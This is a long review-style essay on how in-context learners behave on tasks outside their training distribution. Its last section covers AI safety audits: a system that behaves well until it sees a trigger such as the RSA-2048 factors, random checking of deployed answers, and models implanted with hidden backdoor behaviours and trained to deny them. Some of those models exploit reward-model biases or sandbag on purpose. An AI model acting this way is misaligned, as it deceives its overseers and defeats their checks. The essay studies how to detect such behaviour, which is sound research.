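After 100 flips of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least six in about 62 percent of runs. The odds are then at least 64 to 1, and the Bayesian is more than 98 percent sure of one of two wrong answers. After 10,000 flips, the numbers differ by at least six in about 96 percent of runs. The Bayesian can still switch to favouring the other coin if the lead passes from heads to tails.

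Once the Bayesian has committed to one coin, the expected loss per flip is −½ ln(2/3) − ½ ln(1/3), or 0.752 nats. Predicting an even chance would give a loss of 0.693 nats, about 0.06 less. The Bayesian's prediction was exactly right before the first flip, because the average of 2/3 and 1/3 is 1/2, and further data make it worse. A predictor that ignored the data and kept equal weight on both coins would have no excess loss. Huszár argues more generally that some fixed mixture of the training tasks may predict an outlying task better than the Bayesian posterior, which eventually settles on a single task.

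Ye and Namkoong have a theorem about exchangeable models that predict i.i.d. data from outside their family of tasks. Under smoothness conditions, such a model's average excess loss per item is at most that of the closest task in the family, plus a term that shrinks roughly like (ln T)/T over T items. With one unknown parameter, the main part of this term is about 0.0025 nats for 1,000 items. Huszár's example uses a prior on two coins, which doesn't meet these conditions, but the model's long-run excess loss is still the same as for the closest coin, 0.06 nats.

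They think this partly explains why in-context learning works well when the distribution changes. How reassuring that is depends on how close the nearest training task is to the new one. If the training set had also included coins with heads rates of 0.45 and 0.55, the long-run excess loss on a fair coin would be only about 0.005 nats.

### What training leaves undetermined

A trained network won't necessarily make the exact Bayesian predictions in this example. Huszár's main point is that long, balanced sequences are so rare in training that the loss hardly constrains what the network predicts after them. Those predictions could match the Bayesian ones, be better or be nonsense.

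Suppose a network matches the Bayesian predictor except after 100 flips with between 45 and 55 heads, where it predicts an even chance. About 1 percent of training sequences fall in this range, so the difference adds less than 0.0006 nats to an expected loss of about 0.64 on the next flip. A fair coin produces a count in this range about 73 percent of the time, and the network then predicts the correct probability.

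Another network might predict a 90 percent chance of heads in the same range. That adds about 0.006 nats to its training loss on the next flip. On a fair coin, the expected loss of each such prediction is 0.51 nats higher than that of a prediction of 50 percent. This excess is nearly nine times the excess from the Bayesian's mistake.

At 100 flips, training would still tend to correct both networks. Ten million training sequences would include about 100,000 with between 45 and 55 percent heads, which is enough to learn from. At 1,000 flips, fewer than one training sequence in ten trillion falls in that range, so errors there would not noticeably raise either network's training loss. A network's predictions there depend on its architecture and how optimisation went, so two networks with the same training loss could behave quite differently.

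Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer on eight urns, each with its own mix of 12 colours, and then gave it 16 draws that did not come from any of them. The hidden mixes they recovered by simulation were close to the exact posterior for a prior on the eight training urns, so in this case the network made roughly the same mistake as a Bayesian with that prior. In a regression version, the simulation results matched neither of two Bayesian references, and the researchers could not tell whether the network had departed from both or the simulation method had failed. Each comparison used a short input, and the coin example suggests that the network could differ more from a Bayesian on longer ones.

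### Synthetic tables and real ones

Tabular foundation models raise the same issue in everyday use. They typically predict one column of a table, such as whether a loan was repaid, from the other columns, and each row is an example. TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a prior-data fitted network trained on tables generated by a program.

A random split didn't separate the synthetic tables from the user's table. Anyone could tell a hospital's records from a generator's output, so the argument that swaps a held-out task with a training task doesn't apply. Good results depend on the generator producing tables whose columns are related in much the same way as the real table's, though the tables can differ in other respects.

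This approach seems to work well for small tables. Aswadi and colleagues describe TabPFN as the state of the art for classification and regression on small real-world tables. Ye and Namkoong note that Hollmann and colleagues found such networks competitive on real data even when the tables were longer than those in training.

Hollmann and colleagues designed the 2023 version of TabPFN for tables with up to 1,000 training rows, 100 numerical columns and ten classes, with no missing values. In 2025 they extended the range to about 10,000 rows and 500 columns. Tables with many more rows or columns are outlying tasks that a user can recognise by their size.

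It is harder to recognise a small table whose columns are related in a way that the generator never produces. The fair-coin example suggests one warning sign. More rows should improve the network's predictions on a table that suits it, so a user can give it 100, 300 and then 1,000 rows. If its accuracy levels off while a model trained only on this table keeps improving, the network's prior is probably a poor fit. A table with 1,000 rows has enough data for this comparison, unlike a few-shot task with five adaptation examples.

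The network's uncertainty estimates are less reliable. Row order doesn't affect TabPFN's predictions, but Aswadi and colleagues report that Nagler and Rügamer found in 2025 that it violates the martingale property, which requires that predictions not drift on average as the model simulates more data. Nagler and Rügamer therefore use TabPFN only for the first prediction, then switch to a standard statistical update that has the property. Ng and colleagues found that TabPFN also fails a weaker condition, which requires only that this drift disappear as the simulated data grow. Even so, the uncertainty ranges they built from its simulated data contained the true value about as often as they should. Fortini and colleagues tested another weak condition, but the test required so much simulation that their results were inconclusive.

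The rows of a real table may not be exchangeable either. Loan applications from five years come from changing economic conditions, and a random split puts rows from every year into both the input and the test set. The measured error then estimates the error on new applications from the same mix of years. A bank that wants to predict next year's repayments should hold out the most recent year instead, though that tests only one year-to-year change.

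## In-context learning on tasks outside the pretraining distribution, 2022 to 2026

Nobody can write down the distribution that real tables come from, so it is hard to say how far a hospital's table lies from the synthetic tables used to train TabPFN. To measure how a network behaves on outlying tasks, researchers therefore use tasks simple enough that they can choose both the pretraining and test distributions, usually linear regression.

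Each task is a list of d coefficients, w. An example consists of an input x, which is a list of d random numbers, and a label

y = w · x + noise,

where w · x multiplies each number in x by its coefficient and adds up the results. A transformer receives several examples with the same w, then one more input, and has to output its label. Meta-training, which papers on in-context learning call pretraining, repeats this for many tasks and minimises the squared error. After that, the examples in the input are the network's only information about a new w.

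In 2022 Garg and colleagues found that transformers trained this way were about as accurate as ordinary least squares, the textbook method that picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the examples. The transformers also stayed accurate under some changes to how the inputs were drawn. In 2023 Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni trained transformers on mixtures of several kinds of function, such as linear functions and sine waves. Given examples of one kind, the networks identified the kind and predicted well. They did badly on functions outside the mixture, including combinations of a linear function and a sine wave, so being able to choose among familiar kinds of function evidently did not enable them to learn a new kind.

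### How many training tasks are enough

Garg and colleagues drew a new task for every training sequence. In 2023 Raventós and colleagues instead drew a fixed list of tasks from a normal distribution and reused it throughout training. They compared the trained transformer with two estimators. The first, a memorising predictor, allows only the tasks on the list. Its estimate of the coefficients is

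Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/(2σ²)),

where Eᵢ is the total squared error of training task i on the examples and σ² is the noise variance. This is the exact Bayesian predictor for the training sequences, so no other predictor has a lower average error on them. The second estimator is ridge regression, which is least squares with some shrinkage towards zero. It is the exact Bayesian predictor if the coefficients can take any value and follow a normal distribution.

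Suppose the list contains only two lines, with slopes 1 and −1, and a new line has slope 2. If the noise variance is 1 and the predictors see 20 examples whose best-fitting slope is exactly 2, the memorising predictor estimates a slope of 1, the nearest on its list. Ridge regression with a standard normal prior estimates about 1.90.

With few training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and failed on new tasks. Above a threshold number of training tasks, its predictions were close to those of ridge regression and it did well on new tasks, although memorising would have given it a lower training error. Raventós and colleagues called this behaviour non-Bayesian because ridge regression is not the best predictor for a fixed list of tasks.

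In experiments like this one, the training tasks and the new tasks are independent draws from the same normal distribution, so they are exchangeable and the guarantees for i.i.d. tasks apply. Several later papers nevertheless describe the new tasks as out-of-distribution. A transformer that memorises 50 tasks and fails on the next one has overfitted to a small sample of tasks, much as an ordinary model can overfit to a small sample of images.

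### Training on part of a sphere

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested tasks from outside the training distribution's support. Each task was a list of ten coefficients whose squares add up to 1, which makes it a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. They fixed one point as the pole and drew training tasks uniformly from a cap, the region within some angle φ of the pole. The cap is half the sphere at φ = 90° and the whole sphere at φ = 180°.

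Twelve transformers, with φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, each trained on about 7.4 million sequences of 50 examples, with a new task for every sequence. The transformers were then tested on tasks from bands 5° wide, at increasing distances from the pole. In the farthest band, which began at 175°, the coefficients were nearly the exact opposite of those at the pole.

Transformers trained on caps narrower than about 120° were accurate only within their caps. With caps of about 120° or wider, the error was low and nearly the same in every band, including bands that had supplied no training tasks. When Goddard and colleagues added noise with variance 0.25 to the labels, this change occurred at about 135°.

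An exact Bayesian predictor would have done much worse outside the cap. Its prior assigns zero probability to tasks there, so with enough examples its estimate settles near the point of the cap closest to the true task. For a cap of 120° and a test task at 175°, that point is 55° away, and the expected squared error is 2 − 2 cos 55°, or about 0.85, compared with 1 for predicting zero for every label. The transformers generalised because training had not made them exact Bayesian predictors for the cap. Even those trained on caps of 45° to 105° did better than the Bayesian predictor in the farthest band, though not well.

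In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so the transformer that generalised everywhere after training on a 120° cap had trained on about 94 percent of the task space. The 105° cap, which wasn't wide enough, covers 78 percent. The result is therefore less encouraging for anyone whose training tasks cover only a small part of what could occur. But the share covered can't be the whole explanation, because the change to generalising everywhere stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap covers 75 percent. Goddard and colleagues have no theory of why it happens at this angle.

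The angle also depended on the kind of task. It was about 135° with yes-or-no labels. When each task was a small nonlinear network, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how the network's parameters were sampled. Changing the transformer from two layers to three or ten made no difference.

Transformers trained on narrow caps beat least squares on short sequences from those caps. Even with no examples, predicting with the pole's coefficients gives an expected squared error of at most 0.07 on tasks from the 15° cap, compared with 1 for predicting zero. With long sequences, the examples determine the coefficients almost completely, and the transformer trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares even on tasks from that cap.

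Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 transformers on fixed lists of 4 to 2,048 tasks, varying both the number of tasks and the width of the cap. Transformers trained on too few tasks failed on new tasks even near the pole. Wider caps needed longer lists, perhaps because the same number of tasks is spread more thinly over a larger area. Transformers trained on more tasks from a narrow cap handled new tasks from that cap but not from outside it. Only transformers trained on many tasks from a wide cap worked on the whole sphere.

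### Which directions the training tasks cover

Theorists can calculate the error exactly for linear attention, a simplified version of a transformer layer. In its simplest form, a trained layer outputs

prediction = x · (Ac), where c = (1/n) × Σ yᵢxᵢ.

Here c is a rough estimate of the task's coefficients from n examples, and A is a matrix that training determines. Suppose the inputs are standard normal and s is the average squared size of the training tasks' coefficients in some principal direction of the task distribution. The best A then keeps this share of the estimate in that direction:

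s / (s + (s + S + σ²)/n),

where S is the sum of s over all directions. This is shrinkage again, with a separate amount for each direction.

In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) used such a layer to show how training on varied tasks can help with tasks that had zero probability in training. For instance, suppose half the training tasks depend only on a patient's age and half only on blood pressure. No training task depends on both, but the share kept approaches 1 in both directions as n grows, because s is positive in each. The layer can therefore learn a new task that depends on both.

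In their theorem, each training task comes from one of several perpendicular subspaces, and the test tasks come from any subspace that combines them with fixed weights. The expected error then falls to σ², the unavoidable noise. If the test tasks are tilted out of the combined span of the training subspaces by an angle θ, the error is instead

q sin²θ + σ²,

where q is the number of directions that the training tasks cover. Since q is also the average squared size of the test tasks, the layer misses a quarter of their signal at 30° and all of it at 90°.

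The proof assumes a single linear layer trained to its optimum, standard normal inputs, and sequences of unlimited length in both training and testing. Sequence length matters for rare directions. If there is no noise and s is 0.5 in each of ten directions and 0.001 in an eleventh, a layer trained on sequences of 100 examples keeps 90 percent of the estimate in the ten common directions and 2 percent in the rare one. With 10,000 examples per sequence, it keeps 67 percent in the rare direction. Where s is exactly zero, it keeps nothing at any sequence length.

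An exact Bayesian predictor would do worse than the linear layer on the patient who differs from the training tasks. If the true coefficients for age and blood pressure are both 1, the Bayesian predictor eventually keeps one and sets the other to zero, because no training task used both. The linear layer generalises because it can't represent a rule of that form.

Kwon and colleagues got similar results with a small GPT-2-style transformer, which learned tasks inside the span and failed outside it. They describe the failure as a fundamental limitation of in-context learning. Two architectures and one family of tasks are limited evidence for such a broad claim, though Hill, Eyre and Creager also reported in 2025 that transformers fail on linear tasks perpendicular to those in training.

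Training tasks that cover every direction aren't always enough for a full transformer either. Even a 15° cap contains tasks with components in all ten directions, so with long sequences the linear layer would handle every task on the sphere. It would do equally well at both poles, because reversing the sign of every label reverses the sign of its predictions. Yet the transformers that Goddard and colleagues trained on narrow caps failed at the opposite pole. A full transformer can learn that all its training tasks lie near one pole, which makes its predictions worse on tasks elsewhere.

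### An alignment measure

Real training uses limited numbers of tasks and sequences. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived the error of a linear attention layer in this case, for large d and normally distributed tasks centred on zero. C_train and C_test are the covariance matrices of the training and test tasks, which record how much the coefficients vary in each direction. The error is

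a scalar term + trace(C_test × K)/d.

The only property of the test tasks that affects the scalar term is their overall size. The matrix K assigns a penalty to each direction, based on the training distribution, the number of training tasks, the sequence length and the noise. The second term multiplies the test tasks' variance in each direction by that direction's penalty and sums the results. Penalties are largest in the directions where the training tasks varied least. Letey and colleagues proved this for more than d² training sequences and conjecture that it holds generally.

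A simpler measure uses the inverse of the training variance as the penalty. Suppose two directions have training variances of 1.8 and 0.2. If the test tasks have the same variances, the measure is 1. If all their variance is in the first direction, it falls to 0.56, and if all of it is in the second, it rises to 5. The test tasks can therefore be easier than the training tasks if they vary only in ways that were common in training. K improves on this measure by accounting for how well the layer can learn the training variances from limited data.

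Adding training tasks lowered the error when the training and test tasks varied in similar directions. When the test tasks varied mainly in directions that were weak in training, adding training tasks could raise the error, or lower it at first and then raise it. Myren and colleagues' results on earthquake recordings suggest that a wider spread of tasks does not always help either.

Training on the test distribution itself is not always best either. When training tasks were scarce, concentrating them in the most important directions could reduce the error, because the layer learned those few directions better than it would have learned many. This advantage faded as the number of tasks grew, and too much concentration increased the error.

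Letey and colleagues tested whether the measure applies beyond linear attention by training a small two-layer transformer and evaluating it on many task distributions. The rank correlation between their measure and the transformer's error was 0.99. The simple measure based on inverse variances reached 0.96, so it may be enough for ranking test distributions.

### Why transformers stop memorising, and start again

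None of this explains why a transformer trained on a fixed list of tasks would approach ridge regression when memorising has a lower training error. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, attribute it to a preference for simple solutions. They trained transformers on regression, classification and draws from urns. In each case, the network's predictions lay between those of a memorising predictor, whose prior is the list of training tasks, and a generalising predictor, whose prior is the distribution that the list came from. They model the output as a weighted average of the two. If p is the weight on memorising, then

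ln(p/(1 − p)) = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK.

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the amount by which the generalising predictor's training loss exceeds the memorising predictor's. ΔK is the extra complexity of the memorising predictor, which has to store every task. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity from the size of the compressed code and data each predictor needs, adjusted by a fitted power β.

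Early in training, ΔK dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, the first term can overtake ΔK, and the network starts to memorise when N reaches (ΔK/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α)). If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of ΔK to ΔL would make the generalising phase last four times as long. More training tasks increase ΔK, so the switch comes later and may not occur before training ends, which would look like a threshold in the number of tasks.

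After Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ in each setting, the model matched the transformers closely. In regression, it explained 97 percent of the variation in their predictions. They fitted and tested it on sequences from training tasks, so the evidence that it describes behaviour on new tasks is less direct. They also dispute Raventós and colleagues' finding that, with many tasks, further training only brings a transformer closer to ridge regression. In their runs, transformers trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorising. Wider networks memorised more readily, so making a network larger could worsen its performance on new tasks.

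In October 2026 Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived the timing of this switch without fitting any parameters. Their tasks are topics, each with its own probabilities for V possible words, and a document is T independent words from one topic. With a uniform prior over topics, the best predictor for a new topic gives a word the probability

(times the word has appeared so far + 1)/(t + V)

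after t words. For V = 2 this is the formula for the small Pólya urn, known since the eighteenth century as Laplace's rule of succession. It doesn't depend on the training topics at all, and the amount of data needed to learn it does not grow with their number.

To specialise, a network has to learn the word probabilities of all D training topics, which are D(V − 1) separate numbers. Cagnetta and Christensen show that, after N documents, the best possible learner's average excess loss per word is approximately

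D(V − 1)/(2NT).

With 512 topics, 32 words and 128 words per document, this is 0.062 nats after 1,000 documents and 0.006 after 10,000. Specialising improves predictions from short inputs. Identifying one of 512 known topics takes about 6.2 nats of evidence, which a document supplies quickly. Estimating a topic from scratch still leaves an excess loss of roughly 0.12 nats per word after 128 words.

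A one-layer transformer trained with these settings improved at first on both training topics and new ones. Its loss on new topics then rose while its loss on training topics kept falling. An engineer could detect this by validating on new topics, but one who used only fresh documents from the training topics would keep the most specialised version. In a related experiment with 64 words and only 32 training topics, the transformer's predictions for new topics were worse than giving every word the same probability. With 8,192 training topics, it followed the general formula on both training and new topics.

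Cagnetta and Christensen argue that a flexible enough network must eventually specialise. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) say in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* that a network of fixed size may not be flexible enough. Their tasks are Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. The best general strategy is to count how often each state has followed the current one earlier in the sequence.

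Gibson and colleagues found that transformers trained on few chains memorised them and never learned this strategy. Above a first threshold in the number of chains, the transformers learned the strategy but later switched to memorising. Above a second threshold, they appear to keep the strategy indefinitely, probably because they can no longer store all the chains. Between the thresholds, the time they spent using the strategy was roughly proportional to the inverse square of the distance to the second threshold.

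### When departing from exact Bayes helps

A transformer that stops short of memorising its training tasks loses some accuracy on them but gains accuracy on new tasks from the same source. The size of the gain depends on whether it can distinguish new tasks from training tasks. The model that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted gives the two predictors the same weights for every sequence. In the earlier example with training slopes of 1 and −1, suppose the weight on memorising is 0.9. For the new line with slope 2, the weighted average of the two predictions is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.90, or about 1.09, and more examples barely improve it.

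A predictor could instead start with a 90 percent probability that the task is on the list and update it from the examples. If the squares of the 20 inputs add up to 20, the probability that the task is new rises from 10 percent to more than 99 percent, and the estimate is 1.90. The models for basket trials can similarly exclude an unusual disease from the pool.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found signs that a trained network can treat familiar and new tasks differently. They trained transformers on rolls of loaded dice from a fixed set and examined the networks' internal activity, a long list of numbers at each step. Each training die had its own direction. For rolls of a familiar die, the activity was a mixture of these directions, with weights close to the Bayesian probabilities of the dice. For new dice,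 the networks often encoded the observed frequencies in directions nearly perpendicular to those for the training dice. This second encoding appeared only when the training set had enough dice.

The generalising predictor in these studies is also Bayesian, with the original task distribution as its prior, so it still shrinks outlying tasks towards the centre. The contrast between the two predictors therefore explains the results of Raventós and colleagues better than those of Goddard and colleagues. In the main experiment on the sphere, every training sequence had a new task, so there was no fixed list of tasks to memorise, and the predictor with the correct prior fails outside the cap. The transformers trained on wide caps did something closer to least squares. A preference for simple solutions might explain this too, since least squares is simpler than a rule that accounts for the cap's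 edge, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Language models and artificial puzzles

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, looked for similar limits in language models trained on ordinary text. The study, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, covers GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, with 1.89 million predictions for each. Its nine tasks include deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of zeros, whether one string is another reversed, and whether a list of moves solves a maze. The inputs used artificial symbols as far as possible, to stop the models from relying on what they knew about language.

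Each prompt contained one query and between 0 and 100 examples. De Wynter also varied the instructions, for instance by leaving them out, replacing them with random words, or asking for step-by-step reasoning. The examples came from one random generator, as did one of the five test sets of queries. The other four test sets came from generators whose probabilities differed from the first generator's by up to 0.2, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85.

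Average accuracy rose with more examples and peaked at 50 to 100. Differences between models and between prompts shrank as examples were added, and instructions made of random words eventually worked nearly as well as sensible ones. A Bayesian predictor would show a similar pattern, because evidence from the examples gradually outweighs its prior.

Accuracy fell as the queries became less like the examples. De Wynter reports this decline as the slope of a fitted line. The unit appears to be percentage points per step between the five test sets, which fits the reported spread in accuracy. The last column converts the slopes into a total drop from the first test set to the last.

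| Type of prompt | Average slope | Approximate total drop |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | −0.4 | 2 points |
| Description of the task | −0.5 | 2 points |
| Instructions the model had refined itself | −0.5 | 2 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −1.4 | 6 points |

GPT-4o was the most sensitive model, losing about 11 points with step-by-step reasoning, but step-by-step prompts gave the best results on four of the nine tasks. This resembles the trade-off on the sphere, where transformers specialised on a narrow cap did better inside it and worse outside, but the study doesn't show that the two have the same cause.

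These average drops are small, perhaps partly because many of the averages were only around 50 percent, which left little accuracy to lose. The averages were low partly because answers in the wrong format counted as errors. The differences between tasks were much larger. The best prompt averaged 94 percent for finding a pattern in a string and 63 percent for checking a maze solution, although a simple machine that reads its input once can do either task. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one, and the differences between tasks support that conclusion better than the slopes do.

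De Wynter also notes that traditional methods beat the language models' average accuracy on half of the tasks used to compare them. In counting zeros, a small neural network reached 95 percent accuracy, while the language models' average peaked at 80 percent. But the small network had 2,000 training examples, and the language models had at most 100.

The regression findings apply only loosely to de Wynter's study because the experiments changed different things. Goddard and colleagues changed the rule that connects inputs to labels but not the input distribution. De Wynter kept the rule and drew the queries from a different distribution than the examples, which breaks exchangeability within a task but not across tasks. The closest regression result is Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's 2023 finding that transformers failed when the input distribution changed. Goddard and colleagues suspect that the training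 inputs in that study were not varied enough. When they restricted the inputs to a cap and left the tasks unrestricted, they saw a less clear-cut change at about 105°.

We also cannot tell which of de Wynter's puzzles were outlying tasks for these models, because the models' training text is too large and too poorly documented. Unfamiliar symbols don't show that a puzzle was outlying, since a model may have met many versions of it in other symbols. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and de Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps on their own. De Wynter expects reasoning models to score higher but still to perform unevenly on related tasks and to lose accuracy when the queries differ from the examples.

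## Safety audits trained on implanted behaviours, 2020 to 2026

A language model's score on one set of puzzles is a poor guide to its score on the next when nobody knows which puzzles were in its training data. AI safety researchers have the same difficulty with higher stakes, because they want to know how a system will behave in situations its developers never tested. In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) suggested avoiding this problem by using a neural network only on questions sampled in the same way as questions that people have already answered.

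Christiano imagines a set of old forecasting questions with known answers and a set of new ones about the coming years. The usual approach trains a network on the old questions and applies it to the new ones, so the forecasts depend on how the network happens to generalise. In his scheme, people rather than the network decide what the past implies about the future. They study the old data and forecast the answers to a random sample of the new questions, and a network learns to imitate these forecasts and then answers the rest. Because the sample is random, the questions that people answered are exchangeable with those left to the network.

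If there is too much old data for anyone to read, the scheme also has to find a set of background notes Z that summarises it. The best notes maximise

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over the old questions x and their answers y. Prior(Z) is how plausible people find the notes, and f is a network's prediction of how someone who accepted the notes would answer. A later explanation, *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, calls the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

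In the comments on Christiano's post, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that such a network could still fail disastrously. Suppose it trains on N questions, answers 10N more, and gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. It has about a 90 percent chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training, and about a 63 percent chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that random sampling bounds only the average quality of the answers. He thought that bound was still progress, because without it a developer can't count on good behaviour even on average.

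### Checks that continue during deployment

Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, doubted that the questions could ever be truly i.i.d., because a system answers some of them in training and others in deployment. Even if the questions are shuffled, the system still answers them on different dates, and a capable system might find a clue to the date. The standard example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A system could behave well until it came across the factors and badly from then on, and no earlier test would reveal this.

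One remedy is to keep checking the system's answers. Suppose it gives 10,000 answers a day and people check 100 of them at random. If it starts to get one answer in ten wrong, the first day's checks have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of missing the problem. This argument again relies on exchangeability, but between checked and unchecked answers from the same day, so it works whatever the training questions were like. Training on questions similar to those the system will face still matters, because it makes good answers more likely.

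The system must not be able to predict which answers people will check, and the people must be able to recognise a bad answer. Checking also comes too late for some purposes. In this example, the system gives about 1,000 wrong answers on the first day, and a single catastrophic answer has a 1 percent chance of being checked.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out an argument of this kind for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Two AI systems debate whether each of the agent's actions is right, a simulated human judge decides who won, and the agent trains on the results throughout deployment. If retraining happens every k decisions and no single decision can cost more than ρ, the total loss over T decisions, relative to an aligned system, grows at most in proportion to

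ρk√T.

With ρ at 1 and k at 100, this bound allows an average loss of 0.1 per decision over a million decisions and 0.01 over 100 million, ignoring constants. If one decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ would be so large that the bound would be useless. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the argument to low-stakes settings, such as a regularly reset datacentre with no outside connection. The bound also assumes a perfect training objective, and they don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind.

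### One adapter for thousands of fine-tuned models

Random checks are least useful when the bad behaviour is hidden. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, can teach a model to behave differently after one particular phrase. An auditor who doesn't know the phrase could check thousands of answers and find nothing wrong. Some researchers have therefore tried to train models to describe what fine-tuning has taught them. This training requires models whose hidden behaviours are already known, so the researchers implant the behaviours themselves.

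Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) call their version Diff Interpretation Tuning in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They made 4,760 fine-tuned copies of a small language model, each of which brought up its own hidden topic, such as basketball, whenever a message began with a certain code. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to any copy, using 4,660 of the copies, and tested it on the other 100. With the adapter attached, a copy should name its topic when asked what it was trained on.

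On Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, the answers for the held-out copies scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. When the copies were asked directly, without the adapter, their answers scored 1.21. The adapter also worked when the hidden trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, scoring 4.66. A version trained to reveal the codes themselves got none right in 100 attempts on any of five models.

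In a second experiment, each copy had learned about one invented news event, and another adapter had to produce the headline. It scored 4.22 on held-out events. Each adapter did much worse on the other's task. The one trained on topics scored 1.25 on news events, and the one trained on news scored 1.22 on topics, hardly better than asking directly. The 4,660 training copies provide plenty of evidence about the next hidden topic, but because they all share one kind of behaviour, they count as only a single example when the claim is about other kinds.

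### Introspection adapters

In April 2026, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried the same approach with larger models and many more kinds of behaviour. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Start with one language model, usually Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and write descriptions of several hundred behaviours. Examples include mentioning tidal pools in any context, playing down fire risks, and adding errors only when asked to fix spelling.
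2. For most behaviours, instruct a model to act that way, discard the answers that don't show the behaviour, and fine-tune a copy on the rest. This produced 682 copies in eight categories.
3. Train one adapter on many copies together. Each copy receives questions about its unusual characteristics, and training adjusts only the adapter, so as to make the correct description more probable.
4. Attach the adapter to a tenth of the copies, held back from step 3, and collect its reports. Then train it further to favour accurate reports over inaccurate ones.

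If M is the original model, Δᵢ the change that fine-tuning made to copy i, and A the adapter, step 3 minimises the average of

−log p(description of behaviour i | question; M + Δᵢ + A).

Each fine-tuned copy is a task, and a model an auditor wants to investigate is the held-out task. The information about a new task comes from Δ, the changes to the model's weights, rather than from adaptation examples in the usual sense.

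The adapter doesn't seem to need much capacity. On a 14-billion-parameter model, adding one fixed vector to the activations at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the model already holds the information in a usable form and that the adapter mainly brings it out. The training and test tasks may therefore rely on the same existing ability of the model, which would help explain why adapters work on behaviours unlike those in training.

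### Tests on models built by others

Shenoy and colleagues ran a harder test on AuditBench, a benchmark released the same year. It has 56 models, made by taking 14 worrying behaviours, such as secretly promoting a country's geopolitical interests, and implanting each in four ways. The models were also trained not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent investigates each model with a given tool and succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. The agent succeeded 59 percent of the time with the introspection adapter, 53 percent with the next-best tool, and 44 percent with the best method that examines the model's internal activity.

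The 56 models cover 14 behaviours, with four models for each, so they are not 56 independent tests of whether the adapter works on new behaviours. A lead of six percentage points amounts to less than one behaviour out of 14.

Another test used a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. It had learned 52 behaviours that served this hidden goal. Across 100 questions, the adapter revealed 16 of them but never the goal. Without the adapter, the researchers' questions revealed two behaviours. Every copy in the adapter's training had one behaviour and one description of it, so the right answer was never a goal that explained dozens of behaviours.

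The adapter also gave useful but incomplete results on nine models fine-tuned to answer harmful requests written in code. Another language model summarised the adapter's reports into five guesses, and at least one guess was right 57.8 percent of the time. The correct guesses identified the models' willingness to comply but not the code.

Two other models came from an auditing game in which one team trained models to underperform on purpose (sandbagging) and another team failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter attached, 33 percent of the two models' answers described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8 percent for AuditBench models that did not sandbag. A single such answer is therefore weak evidence. If one model in 100 sandbags, it raises the probability that the model is sandbagging from 1 percent to about 2 percent. More answers from the same model add less than independent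 evidence would, because a model that triggers one false report may well trigger others.

Most of the details were wrong too. The answers typically described a model that did badly on some subject unless given a password, which was the pattern in the adapter's training set. Shenoy and colleagues had included sandbagging in this adapter's training because it improved the results on these two models. They left it out for the other main tests, where a mix of six categories had worked best overall. If they chose between these mixes using the test results, the reported scores are somewhat too high.

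False reports are a general problem. On models without any of the trained behaviours, the adapter tends to describe behaviours from its training set. Every model copy in that set had an implanted behaviour, so "nothing unusual" was never a correct answer. A Bayesian who had learned only from those copies would assign zero probability to a model having no implanted behaviour.

### Scores that can't be subtracted

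Shenoy and colleagues report a figure of 77.3 percent for held-out behaviours of the same kinds as those in training. This figure, the 59 percent on AuditBench and the 16 out of 52 all measure different things, so the gap of about 18 points between the first two does not show how much worse the adapter does on new kinds of behaviour.

| Result | Model | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 77.3% | Qwen3-14B | Adapter's answers that correctly describe a held-out behaviour |
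| 59% | Llama 3.3 70B | Investigations in which one of an agent's ten guesses is right |
| 16 of 52 | Llama 3.3 70B | Behaviours mentioned at least once in 100 answers |

Separate runs on Qwen3-14B allow a fairer comparison because they used the first measure for both kinds of test. An adapter trained on seven categories correctly described 64.4 percent of held-out behaviours from those categories but only about 10 percent of AuditBench behaviours, a drop of about 54 points. Larger models seem to do better on AuditBench, though the main AuditBench tests used a different model family and an extra stage of training.

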